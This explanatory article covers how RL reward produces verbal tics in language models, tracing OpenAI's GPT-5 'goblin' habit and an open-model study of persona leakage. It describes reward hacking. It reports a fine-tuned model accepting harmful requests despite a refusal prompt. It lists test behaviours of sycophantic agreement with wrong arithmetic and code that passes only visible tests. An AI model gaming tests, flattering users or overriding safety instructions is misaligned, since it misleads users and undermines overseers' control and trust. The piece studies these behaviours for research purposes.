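# Verbal tics that language models learn from reward: documented cases, how the habits spread, and how they are traced and removed

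## What a verbal tic is and how reward can produce one

Chatbots built on language models tend to acquire pet words and phrases. An early example was the opener "Certainly!", which almost no answer needed. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists it, along with "As an AI language model", among the common signs of over-optimization, which is training that pushes a model too far towards whatever its scoring system favours.

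Researchers call a habit like this a verbal tic, which Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* as "a recurrent expression or discourse pattern only weakly tied to local communicative need". To identify one, an observer has to see the pattern repeatedly, across comparable answers or within one long conversation, and establish that the answers do not need it. The pattern may be a single word, but Wu and colleagues also include stock openings, formulaic contrasts and reassurance that stays the same whatever the user has disclosed. They distinguish tics from sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that the facts do not support. Either can occur without the other, as when an assistant repeats a stock phrase while telling users that they are wrong.

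Most tics do little harm and are interesting mainly because of where they come from. A rare word is easy to count, and a sudden rise in its use can show which part of training changed the model. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces out-of-place mentions of goblins in the metaphors of the company's GPT-5 models to a score used in training.

### Counting a tic

Raw frequency is a poor guide. A manual has to repeat its technical terms, and an explicit "therefore" can help a reader through an argument. When OpenAI searched its training data for animal words that its models overused, most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. Wu and colleagues therefore propose two measures. For a pattern $p$ and a set of $N$ comparable responses, incidence is the share of responses in which the pattern occurs at least once:

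$$I_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in response } i\}$$

Contextually unwarranted incidence keeps only the responses where the pattern was out of place:

$$U_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{p \text{ occurs in response } i\}\,A_{i,p}$$

Here $A_{i,p}$ is 1 if annotators judge at least one occurrence in response $i$ unnecessary or inappropriate, and 0 otherwise. Both measures apply to one model, one language and one subject area at a time.

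In an invented set of 1,000 answers to questions about repairing a bathroom, "grout" occurs in 220 and "crucial" in 150. Their incidences are 22% and 15%, so a plain count would rank "grout" first. Annotators find "grout" out of place in 2 answers and "crucial" out of place in 120. Their unwarranted incidences are therefore 0.2% and 12%, so "crucial" is clearly the more likely tic.

The second measure takes more work, because a program can find a word but people have to judge whether the answer needed it, and they will sometimes disagree. Even the first measure needs a fair baseline. Suppose "crucial" occurs in 3% of repair guides written by people. The model's 15% is five times that rate, but if its answers are three times as long as the guides, and each third has the same independent 3% chance of containing the word, length alone would bring the figure to about 9%. This is why Wu and colleagues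 ask for response lengths to accompany any such count. They also want researchers to find candidate words in one sample and test them in another, because counting the ten strangest words in the same batch they were picked from will show an excess partly by luck.

### From raw text to a chatbot

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. In an example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that had further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

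The first part of that further work is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. The model usually learns to predict only the tokens of the answers, not those of the questions, and it picks up the answers' mannerisms as well. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples, written mostly by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other language models.

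Next comes preference data. A judge, either a person or another AI model, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual method assumes that the chance of a judge preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

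Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 0.2 means that answer 1 wins about 55 times in 100.

That single number has to represent everything the judge cared about. When a judge picks the livelier of two answers, the record shows only the pick, not whether the answer won for its clear explanation, its joke, or the word "marvellous" in its second line. If "marvellous" tends to occur in winning answers, the reward model can learn to reward it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call such traits "survivor features", meaning surface properties that remain when training compresses many human preferences into one score. These features are also easy to produce, so the model being trained can readily use them to raise its score.

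In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, known as rollouts, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model may be the only signal, or developers may add others, such as tests that check a program's output or small rewards for following a set format. The standard setup scores the answer as a whole, so a word that happened to be in a good answer is reinforced as much as the reasoning that earned the score. Over thousands of rollouts, this effect evens out for most words because they appear in bad answers as often as in good ones. But a word that appears more often in high-scoring answers becomes more likely, whether or not it caused the high scores.

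Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model from drifting too far from a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model. The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare the two models' output probabilities. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Lambert reports that many developers removed the penalty as RL runs for reasoning models grew longer.

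### What a small bonus does to one word

With the penalty in place, it is possible to calculate how much a small bonus changes the use of a word. For a given prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ (the model's distribution over possible answers $y$) that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

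where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other policy does as well. Physicists know the same expression as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

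Now let every answer earn the same score, except that answers containing a certain word earn a bonus δ. The formula multiplies the probability of each answer with the word by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ before the division by $Z$, and $Z$ cancels when one compares answers with the word to answers without it. If $p_0$ is the word's incidence in the reference model and $p_1$ its incidence after training, then

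$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = e^{\delta/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The bonus multiplies the word's odds by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference model uses the word in 0.1% of answers and δ/β = 2, the odds start at 0.001/0.999 and grow by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.39, to roughly 0.0074. The word then appears in about 0.73% of answers, or one in 136, up from one in 1,000.

A weak preference can produce a δ/β ratio of 2. Suppose judges pick the answer with the word 55 times in 100, all else being equal, and the reward model captures this exactly. The gap in score is then $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.2. With β at 0.1, δ/β is about 2, which makes the word seven times as common, even though few judges would notice such a preference in themselves.

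The result is also very sensitive to β, because linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) explains. With the bonus still at 0.2, halving β to 0.05 puts the word in 5.2% of answers, and halving it again puts the word in 75%. The paper also shows that when two answers earn equal reward, training keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. So if a model already overuses a phrase after SFT, an RL stage whose reward doesn't depend on the phrase will not correct it.

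The 0.73% figure rests on several assumptions. It assumes that training reaches the optimum, though a real run may stop short. It assumes that every answer with the word gets the same bonus, no matter how often the word occurs or whether it fits. It also assumes that the rest of the score is unrelated to the word. If answers with the word tend to be clearer, they gain from both the bonus and the rest of the score, and if the word makes them worse, they lose points elsewhere. (In either case the factor $e^{\delta/\beta}$ still holds, but relative to the same training without the bonus instead of the reference model.) Finally, the calculation covers a single round with a fixed reference, while modern recipes often run several rounds, in which the model from one round can serve as the starting point of the next.

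The most important assumption is that training includes a KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a few favoured outputs to maximizing expected reward, and the KL penalty opposes that pressure. Without the penalty, the optimum contains only top-scoring answers. If a word earns a tiny bonus that breaks every tie between otherwise equal answers, every answer at the optimum contains it, and only the length of the training run limits how far it spreads.

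### Personas and the two kinds of leak

Chatbots usually receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation. It might give the date or tell the model to talk like a pirate. A model's persona is the character and manner it shows under a given prompt. Without a system prompt, a model shows its default persona, which in most chatbots is a helpful assistant. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the pattern of behaviour from the prompt that elicits it. This distinction is useful here because training can change the pattern while the prompt stays the same.

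Developers sometimes run RL under one persona's prompt with a reward meant for that persona only. The trained habit can still appear when that persona is not in use, which is called persona leakage. This happens because a model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update made under one prompt can change the answers under another. The calculation above does not capture leakage because it treats every prompt separately, so a bonus that applies only under the pirate prompt multiplies the odds of "ahoy" only under that prompt.

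Training in one setting can change a model's behaviour in another, even against explicit instructions. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests with no system prompt present, and acceptance rose from 0% to 100%. When they added a system prompt telling the model to refuse, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2% of the requests, while the original model accepted none. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests, not reinforcement learning on vocabulary, and the behaviour spread from the default setting to a prompted one, the reverse of a persona's habit spreading to the default setting. How closely a behaviour keeps to its training prompt varies a good deal, and Zhao and colleagues call this narrowness and measure it.

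"Leak" can also refer to a hidden system prompt becoming public, which is different from persona leakage. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that a document OpenAI had posted while open-sourcing its coding agent, Codex, revealed the system prompt for GPT-5.5. Persona leakage concerns the model's parameters, which the disclosure did not change, and it can happen while the prompt remains secret. One can check for it by running the model without the persona's prompt, since a leaked habit will persist and one produced only by the instructions will disappear. A disclosed prompt can still be a useful clue to a tic, since developers seldom forbid a word by name unless they have seen too much of it.

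### Five questions for each case

Someone who suspects that a reward produced a tic has several things to establish, and each leaves room for a different mistake.

1. Is the habit overused against a fair baseline? The comparison text should serve a similar purpose and be of similar length. An earlier version of the same model will often do, provided that users are asking both versions for the same sort of thing.

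2. Where is it concentrated? If a model had simply absorbed a fashion from the web, the habit should show up fairly evenly across its uses, as OpenAI reasoned about its goblins. A cluster under one persona or in one kind of task points to the training behind that setting, though the prompt or the topic may also be inviting the word.

3. Which training signal favoured it? Here the cleanest evidence comes from counterfactual pairs, two answers that differ as nearly as possible in one feature only. If a scorer consistently prefers the version with the word, the gap in score is an estimate of δ. Comparing whatever answers a training run happened to produce is easier, but answers with the word may differ from the others in a dozen further ways.

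4. Did it appear outside the rewarded setting? This takes counts from the same stage of training both with and without the persona's prompt. A rise in both fits leakage. It would also fit a second reward that favoured the same word, or a shared batch of example answers that contained it.

5. Did removing the supposed cause remove it? A habit can outlast its cause. Suppose a developer deletes the bonus and carries on training from the model that already uses the word in 0.73% of answers. Answers with and without the word now earn equal reward, so the formula leaves the rate at 0.73%. A sounder test goes back to the model as it was before the bonus and repeats the training without it, which is expensive. Telling the model in its system prompt to avoid the word is cheap and may work, but it gives no information about where the word came from.

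## Goblins in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in early 2026, a ChatGPT user asked on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, "Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?" In one recent chat, the word had appeared three times in four messages. The model's phrases included "hiding exclusions like little goblins" and "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". It seems to have used "goblin" for a small, troublesome detail, where the word "detail" would have been enough.

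OpenAI's own inquiry had begun a few months earlier, with a complaint about something else.

### The first count

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics that might be responsible. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

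"Goblin" became 2.75 times as common. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so the increase could have been from one answer in 100,000 to about one in 36,000, or from one in 100 to about one in 36. At the time, the company did not consider the level especially alarming.

A very small reward is enough to produce a rise like this. In the previous section's calculation, a bonus of δ multiplies the odds of a word by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and a rare word's rate grows by almost the same factor. A 2.75-fold rise needs a δ/β of about 1, so if β is 0.1, the bonus is also about 0.1. A reward model would learn a score gap of that size from judges who picked the goblin answer 52.5% of the time. OpenAI has not published its β for these models or said whether it used a KL penalty, so the example only gives a sense of scale.

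OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may be older than GPT-5.1. The language blogger Ace Linguist (2026) reviewed old chats and concluded that the goblins and gremlins first appeared with GPT-4o, although some of the chats may have used GPT-4.5. Ace Linguist had initially taken them for a deliberate imitation of the humour on Tumblr, a blogging site whose users call themselves things like "art goblin". Such text in the pretraining data could explain where the model got the metaphor. A reward could still have spread it, because rewarding a word makes it more frequent only if the model already uses it occasionally.

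### Two thirds of the goblins in one personality

OpenAI's staff and users noticed a bigger rise in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4, and this time the company broke the mentions down by personality. ChatGPT let users choose among several personalities, each with its own system prompt, and the mentions were especially common in conversations with users who had chosen "Nerdy". Its prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

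Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other personalities together produced 97.5% of the responses and 33.3% of the mentions. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the two rates, relative to the average, and their ratio is

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. In a hypothetical sample of a million responses with 3,000 mentions, 25,000 Nerdy responses would contain 2,000 mentions, or 8 per 100 responses. The other 975,000 would contain 1,000, or about 0.1 per 100.

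The ratio equals how many times as likely a Nerdy answer is to contain "goblin" only if answers that contain the word use it equally often, on average, in both groups. If such answers use it twice on average in the Nerdy group and once in the other, a Nerdy answer would be 39 times as likely to contain it. That gap is still far too large for a general fashion in web text to explain.

But the concentration alone doesn't show that a reward caused the habit. A prompt for playful language will increase mentions of goblins in any model that has learned the joke, and OpenAI acknowledged that the prompt explained part of the habit. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games, which often include goblins.

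The magazine PC Gamer describes a chart, credited to OpenAI, that shows how mentions of goblins changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in each personality. Mentions rose most under Nerdy, followed by Quirky and then Friendly. They rose by 64% in the default personality and fell under Efficient and Professional. If the prompts and the questions stayed roughly the same, these changes must have come from the model itself, and the increase was largest in the playful styles.

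### The audit of the rewards

Because mentions of goblins had become more common from one release to the next, OpenAI suspected the part of its training that taught models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex to help compare the scores of answers that the model had generated during RL. For the same task, some answers contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and others contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out.

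Comparing answers to the same task removes a source of error. A training set might mix riddles with tax questions, and answers to riddles might score higher because riddles leave more room for play. If those answers also mentioned goblins more often, answers with goblins would score higher across the whole set even if the word itself had no effect on the score. They would not have this advantage among answers to a single riddle.

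OpenAI reported "positive uplift in 76.2% of datasets", meaning that in about three quarters of the datasets, which are collections of training tasks, the Nerdy reward scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them. The figure is not the chance that adding "goblin" to an answer raises its score, or the size of the advantage. The Deep Feed (2026), a news site, mistook it for the size of the advantage and reported that creature-word answers scored 76.2% more favourably.

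A reward can oppose goblins on average even when the uplift is positive in 75% of the datasets. For example, answers with goblins might score 0.01 points higher in three hypothetical datasets and 2 points lower in a fourth. OpenAI's real figures were presumably nothing like this, since it described a "clear tendency" across all the datasets, but it did not publish the size of the uplift, so nobody outside the company can work out δ.

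OpenAI also did not publish the number of datasets. The smallest number that can give 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive. If the datasets were independent, a scorer with no preference would reach 16 or more out of 21 about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely by chance. Auditing many reward signals makes a chance result more likely, since the probability that at least one of 20 neutral signals does this well is almost one in four. But OpenAI suspected the personality training before it ran the audit, so it did not single out the Nerdy reward only because its result was the most unusual.

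A larger gap in the evidence is that the answers being compared did not differ only in their creature words. An answer that calls a software bug a goblin is probably livelier in other ways too, and the Nerdy reward was meant to favour lively answers. The high scores might have come from the goblin itself or from the jokes around it. OpenAI wrote that it had "unknowingly" given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures, which is a slightly stronger claim than the audit it described can support. One could check by changing only the word "goblin" to "problem" in a finished answer and scoring both versions, but OpenAI has published no such test.

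The word "goblin" would spread in much the same way whether the reward favored creature metaphors themselves or playful answers that tended to contain goblins, because RL reinforces the whole answer. But the fix depends on which of these the reward favored. A developer could correct a specific preference for creature metaphors. If the reward favored playfulness in general, any replacement reward for playfulness might bring the goblins back or lead the model to overuse some other word.

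### Counts with and without the Nerdy prompt

The reward could explain why mentions of goblins increased under the Nerdy prompt, but it could not by itself explain the third of mentions that appeared in other answers, because OpenAI had applied the reward only in the Nerdy condition. So the company tracked how often both words appeared during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. The rate rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both sets.

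This result helps explain how a habit can be 78 times as common under one prompt and still have leaked almost completely. Suppose "goblin" starts out in 1% of Nerdy samples and 0.02% of the rest, and training makes it four times as common in both. It then appears in 4% and 0.08%. It is 50 times as common in Nerdy samples before and after training, because the prompt sets the starting level and training multiplies it. By the odds formula, a bonus applied under both prompts would also have multiplied both rates equally.

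In ChatGPT, however, the habit grew by a far larger factor under Nerdy than in the default personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, according to the chart that PC Gamer describes. The equal growth was measured in samples taken during training, while the chart compares finished models answering real users. Training after the Nerdy stage may have reduced the habit in the default personality, or the samples without the prompt may have included some from other playful personalities. OpenAI has not explained the difference.

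Transfer from the Nerdy training remains the best explanation of the published evidence, and OpenAI settled on it. A second reward that favored the same words would also produce a parallel rise, but this is less likely because only the Nerdy reward stood out in the audit. The model could also have learned the word before RL, from a shared batch of example answers that often mentioned goblins, but then the rate should have been high from the start, and OpenAI saw it climb. Zhao and colleagues have since studied the same kind of transfer under controlled conditions, using goblin data generated with the opening words of the Nerdy prompt.

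### How reused answers compound a habit

OpenAI also described a loop by which a tic can grow from one round of training to the next:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the answers that earn the reward happen to contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on them produces the word even more readily.

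Reuse in step 4 changes the arithmetic. In the earlier calculation, a word in 0.1% of answers with a δ/β of 2 rose to 0.73%, and the KL penalty kept it from going further. Now suppose that developers fine-tune the next model on a fair sample of those answers, so that it too uses the word 0.73% of the time, and then run RL again with the same bonus and with the new model as the reference. The odds grow by $e^2$ a second time:

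$$0.0010 \;\xrightarrow{\times 7.39}\; 0.0074 \;\xrightarrow{\times 7.39}\; 0.0547$$

Odds of 0.0547 mean that about 5.2% of answers, or one in 19, contain the word. A third round would raise the share to 29% and a fourth to 75%. Two rounds have the same effect as one round with half the penalty, because the penalty measures only the distance from the latest reference model, and each new reference has already moved.

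In this example, copying alone does not make the word more common. If the word appears in 0.73% of a representative sample of answers, a model that imitates the sample will use it in about 0.73% of its own. The growth comes from applying the bonus again. But developers usually keep only the better rollouts, and this selection acts as another reward. If a filter keeps 40% of the answers with goblins and 20% of the others, the odds of a goblin answer double before RL resumes, and the fine-tuned model starts from about 1.5%.

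Reusing a model's answers as training data can also spread a habit from one persona to another. In the invented sample of a million responses, the word "goblin" appeared about 8 times per 100 Nerdy answers and 0.1 times per 100 other answers. If developers pooled all the answers, removed the personality prompts and trained a model to imitate the pool, the model would learn to use the word at the pool's average rate of 0.3 times per 100 answers. Its default persona would then use the word three times as often as before, even if RL had not spread the habit beyond the Nerdy persona.

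OpenAI has not disclosed how it selects rollouts for reuse or whether it keeps the original prompts with them. It searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further checks also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Because the list includes real animals as well as folklore creatures, the habit seems to have been mentioning comic creatures in general, most often goblins.

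The search is evidence for the loop but does not quite establish it. OpenAI reported "many" examples rather than a rate, and a large collection of example answers will contain some goblins for good reasons, such as requests for fairy tales. OpenAI also did not report how many of the examples came from earlier models' rollouts, and step 4 depends on that link. OpenAI presented the loop as a way that later training can spread a tic, but did not estimate how much of the increase came from reuse and how much from RL.

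### Four remedies and one more rise

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Goblin mentions then dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, and the company attributed the drop to the retirement. Based on the earlier shares, the retirement could reduce total mentions by roughly 66% at most, assuming Nerdy's users moved to other personalities and saw goblins mentioned at the usual rate there. The other third would remain, because withdrawing a prompt does not change the model's parameters.

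For the training of later models, OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. It expected both changes to make out-of-place goblins less likely, but gave no figures for either. The filter needs some care, since creature words are sometimes relevant, as when an answer about city birds mentions pigeons. Experiments on text written by models have examined whether filtering out words also removes the underlying preference for them.

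OpenAI found the cause too late to help GPT-5.5, whose training had already started. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, so the habit must have been in the model itself and not just prompted by the Nerdy instructions. The fine-tuning examples are one likely source. The Nerdy reward may have been another, as OpenAI did not say whether it was still in use during GPT-5.5's RL. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the model for a unicorn drawn in keyboard characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

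Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, plotted how often GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words over time. In a statement reproduced in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, Arena confirmed the habit in its own traffic and said it had not instructed the models to avoid mentioning creatures.

When OpenAI's staff began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, they noticed the goblins at once, and the company added a line to the instructions that Codex gives the model. The line bans mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and "other animals or creatures" unless one is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

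Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* quotes an Ars Technica report that the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions and is absent from the instructions for earlier models in the same file. An excerpt in Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* shows the ban near a line telling the model to match the tone of its answer to its personality. That instruction may partly explain why a coding tool needed the ban. OpenAI said that Codex is "quite nerdy".

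An instruction like this can hide a habit while leaving it in the model. OpenAI published a short command for users who wanted the creature mentions back. It copies GPT-5.5's instructions, deletes every line that contains "goblins" and starts Codex with what remains. Anyone could use the command to test the effect of those lines, by running the same coding tasks with and without them and counting the mentions of creatures, but OpenAI has not published such a count.

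*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports a test of five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Each model answered each short question ten times without a system prompt and ten times with the Codex instructions, which include the goblin ban. Asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", the models answered "goblin" 11 times in 50 without the instructions and never with them. Asked for a creature beginning with "G", they answered "goblin" 5 times in 50 without the instructions and 4 times with them, but the ban arguably did not apply because the question makes a creature relevant. The drop on the first question can't be confidently credited to the ban, because the test added it along with thousands of words of other instructions.

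### How strong the case is

The same author could not get the models to bring up goblins in ordinary single answers, and took this as evidence against a habit learned from human feedback. None of GPT-5.5's ten replies to a question about fantasy and adventure mentioned a goblin. But ten replies are too few to rule out the habit, because a model that used the word in 0.73% of its answers would produce ten without a goblin about 93% of the time. It would take about 400 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Asking a model to name a creature also doesn't test the habit in the complaint, which was using goblins as metaphors for bugs and fine print.

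Before OpenAI published its explanation, people had made several other guesses, which the post collected. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a couple of human raters liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their taste. Andy Ayrey, another commentator, pointed to heavy RL on programming problems, since engineers like to call a baffling fault "cursed", and a habit of thought learned there might spread. Ayrey's idea fits the goblins in Codex, but it fits the breakdown by personality much less well, because programming doesn't explain why a chat personality with 2.5% of responses had two thirds of the mentions. Alexander's guess was closer, although OpenAI traced the preference to a reward for one personality and did not report whether people or a model had supplied the judgements behind it.

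The decisive experiment would repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and change nothing else, but OpenAI has not published one. GPT-5.5 is not a substitute, because its training may have included both the reward and the contaminated examples. The drop in March is not one either, because it followed the removal of a prompt. The evidence that the reward caused the habit therefore comes from before any attempted fix. The reward scored answers that mentioned goblins higher on the same tasks, and goblins then became more common where the reward applied.

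The same-task comparison is the stronger part of this evidence because it rules out differences between topics and measures the scores that drove training. Given how RL works, the Nerdy reward very likely contributed to the rise under the Nerdy prompt. The parallel rise without the prompt supports the idea that the habit leaked, but other causes are easier to imagine, and it remains unexplained why the default personality's increase in ChatGPT was milder. The contribution of reused answers has the least support, since OpenAI said only that there were "many" examples.

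The published figures are also all increases or shares, so outsiders cannot tell how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins at the habit's peak. The Hacker News user put it at more than half of all conversations and invited others to search their own histories. Even if that was accurate for one person, the rate per answer may have been low. A word that appears independently in 3.4% of answers has an even chance of appearing at least once in a conversation with 20 answers. This may be why a habit that looked harmless in OpenAI's first count came to annoy people who used the product all day.

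### Goblins after GPT-5.5

Later models should show whether the changes to training worked. In August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, the version of ChatGPT for quick answers, with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises more direct answers, tighter formatting and less unnecessary detail, but does not mention goblins. The accompanying safety document, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports tests for harmful content, factual errors and dangerous capabilities, but has no section on verbal habits.

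Wu and colleagues found that the company's September note on GPT-6 Sol and Luna deals with stock terminology and awkward phrasing, but illustrates the improvement with selected examples and gives no rate across tasks. The company's publications on GPT-6 contain no figures that can be compared with the goblin counts from GPT-5.4.

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study for the search-marketing firm Graphite, places the overuse of goblins in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. The study mentions the goblins only in passing and refers readers to OpenAI's explanation. That explanation appeared before GPT-5.6 existed, which may be why the range stops at GPT-5.5, rather than because the habit ended there. The study's own measurements come from articles, which give less occasion for chatty metaphors than conversation does.

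Those measurements do show how quickly such habits change. Druck compared 10,000 articles by people with 10,000 on the same topics from each of nine models, and looked for words and phrases that a model used unusually often. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are OpenAI models released within months of each other, but only 45% of the habits found in either model appeared in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Mentions of goblins could therefore have become less common in the later models even if OpenAI had not changed the reward or the data.

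## Rebuilding the goblin leak in open models

Researchers outside OpenAI can't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 with one reward changed, but they can train a small open model to mention goblins under one system prompt and count how often it mentions them under others. Zhao and colleagues did this with goblins and three other habits to find out why some habits spread beyond their training prompt and others don't.

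Their explanation, which they call the Persona Hierarchy Model, is that a language model has one default persona, which influences its answers under every prompt, and many local personas, which matter only under certain prompts. If a training prompt brings out something close to the default persona, training changes the shared part of the model and the habit spreads. If the prompt brings out a more distant persona, training mostly changes the local part and the habit stays with that persona.

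This does not fit well with the case that prompted the work. A nerdy personality with its own system prompt seems like a local persona, so a goblin habit learned with that prompt should have appeared only with it.

### Goblins under fifteen prompts

To make the training data, Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer 10,000 user requests from the data used to train Tülu 3. Qwen's instructions combined the opening words of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt with an order to include a goblin in every answer. When asked for the time in Perth, the model mentioned "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". The researchers discarded any answer without a goblin.

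They then fine-tuned models to imitate these answers, leaving out the instruction to mention goblins and using a different system prompt for each run. One prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", others cast the model as a merchant, an angel or an amnesiac, one used the nerdy opening words, and one was made of random tokens. The requests and answers were the same in every run, so large differences in how far the goblins spread must come from the prompt.

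The three other habits were giving unusually short reasoning on mathematics problems, agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic, and cheating on programming tasks by writing code that passes only the visible tests. Combining the four habits with 15 training prompts and two base models (Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) gave 120 fine-tuned models to compare.

### Measuring spread and distance

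Let $B(s;t)$ be how often the habit appears under prompt $s$ in a model trained under prompt $t$. Narrowness is the rate under the training prompt minus the average rate under a set $S$ of other prompts:

$$\Delta(t)=B(t;t)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}B(s;t)$$

The set leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the habit. When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, a narrowness of 16.6 percentage points. The other prompts included Codex's ban on mentioning creatures. A narrowness near zero can mean that the habit spread to all the prompts or that the model barely learned it, so interpreting it requires both rates.

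The distance between personas comes from inside the model, before any fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues put each system prompt in front of 10,000 pieces of web text and recorded the hidden state at the last input token. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The average of these lists at layer $\ell$ is the prompt's persona vector, $\mu_\ell(s)$. Its distance from the vector for no system prompt, $s_0$, is

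$$d(s,s_0)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\bigl[1-\cos\bigl(\mu_\ell(s),\mu_\ell(s_0)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $L$ is a band of middle layers. Two vectors that point the same way have a distance of zero. The nerdy opening words had a distance of 0.0221, which corresponds to an angle of about 12 degrees.

Prompts further from the default produced narrower habits. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four habits, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Distance therefore accounts for about half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. Rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. The researchers use distance as a guide to which of two prompts will confine a habit better, not to predict how far a given habit will spread.

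A further experiment suggests that narrowness depends on the persona in the prompt, and not just on how unusual the prompt is. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice with a trigger in the system prompt, then checked for harmful answers to general questions. Narrowness was 39.3 points when the prompt cast the model as a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy, but only 11.4 with a random code string as the trigger and 8.2 with a session number. The code string was at least as easy to recognize as the homunculus prompt, but it did not describe a character. The experiment compared only four triggers.

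### Where the habit sits in the model

A short header between the user's question and the model's answer marks the start of the assistant's turn. The header is the same under every system prompt, so it is a natural place to look for a shared persona. Zhao and colleagues tested it by activation patching. They ran a fine-tuned model, replaced its internal activations at one layer with those of the original model, and checked whether the habit weakened.

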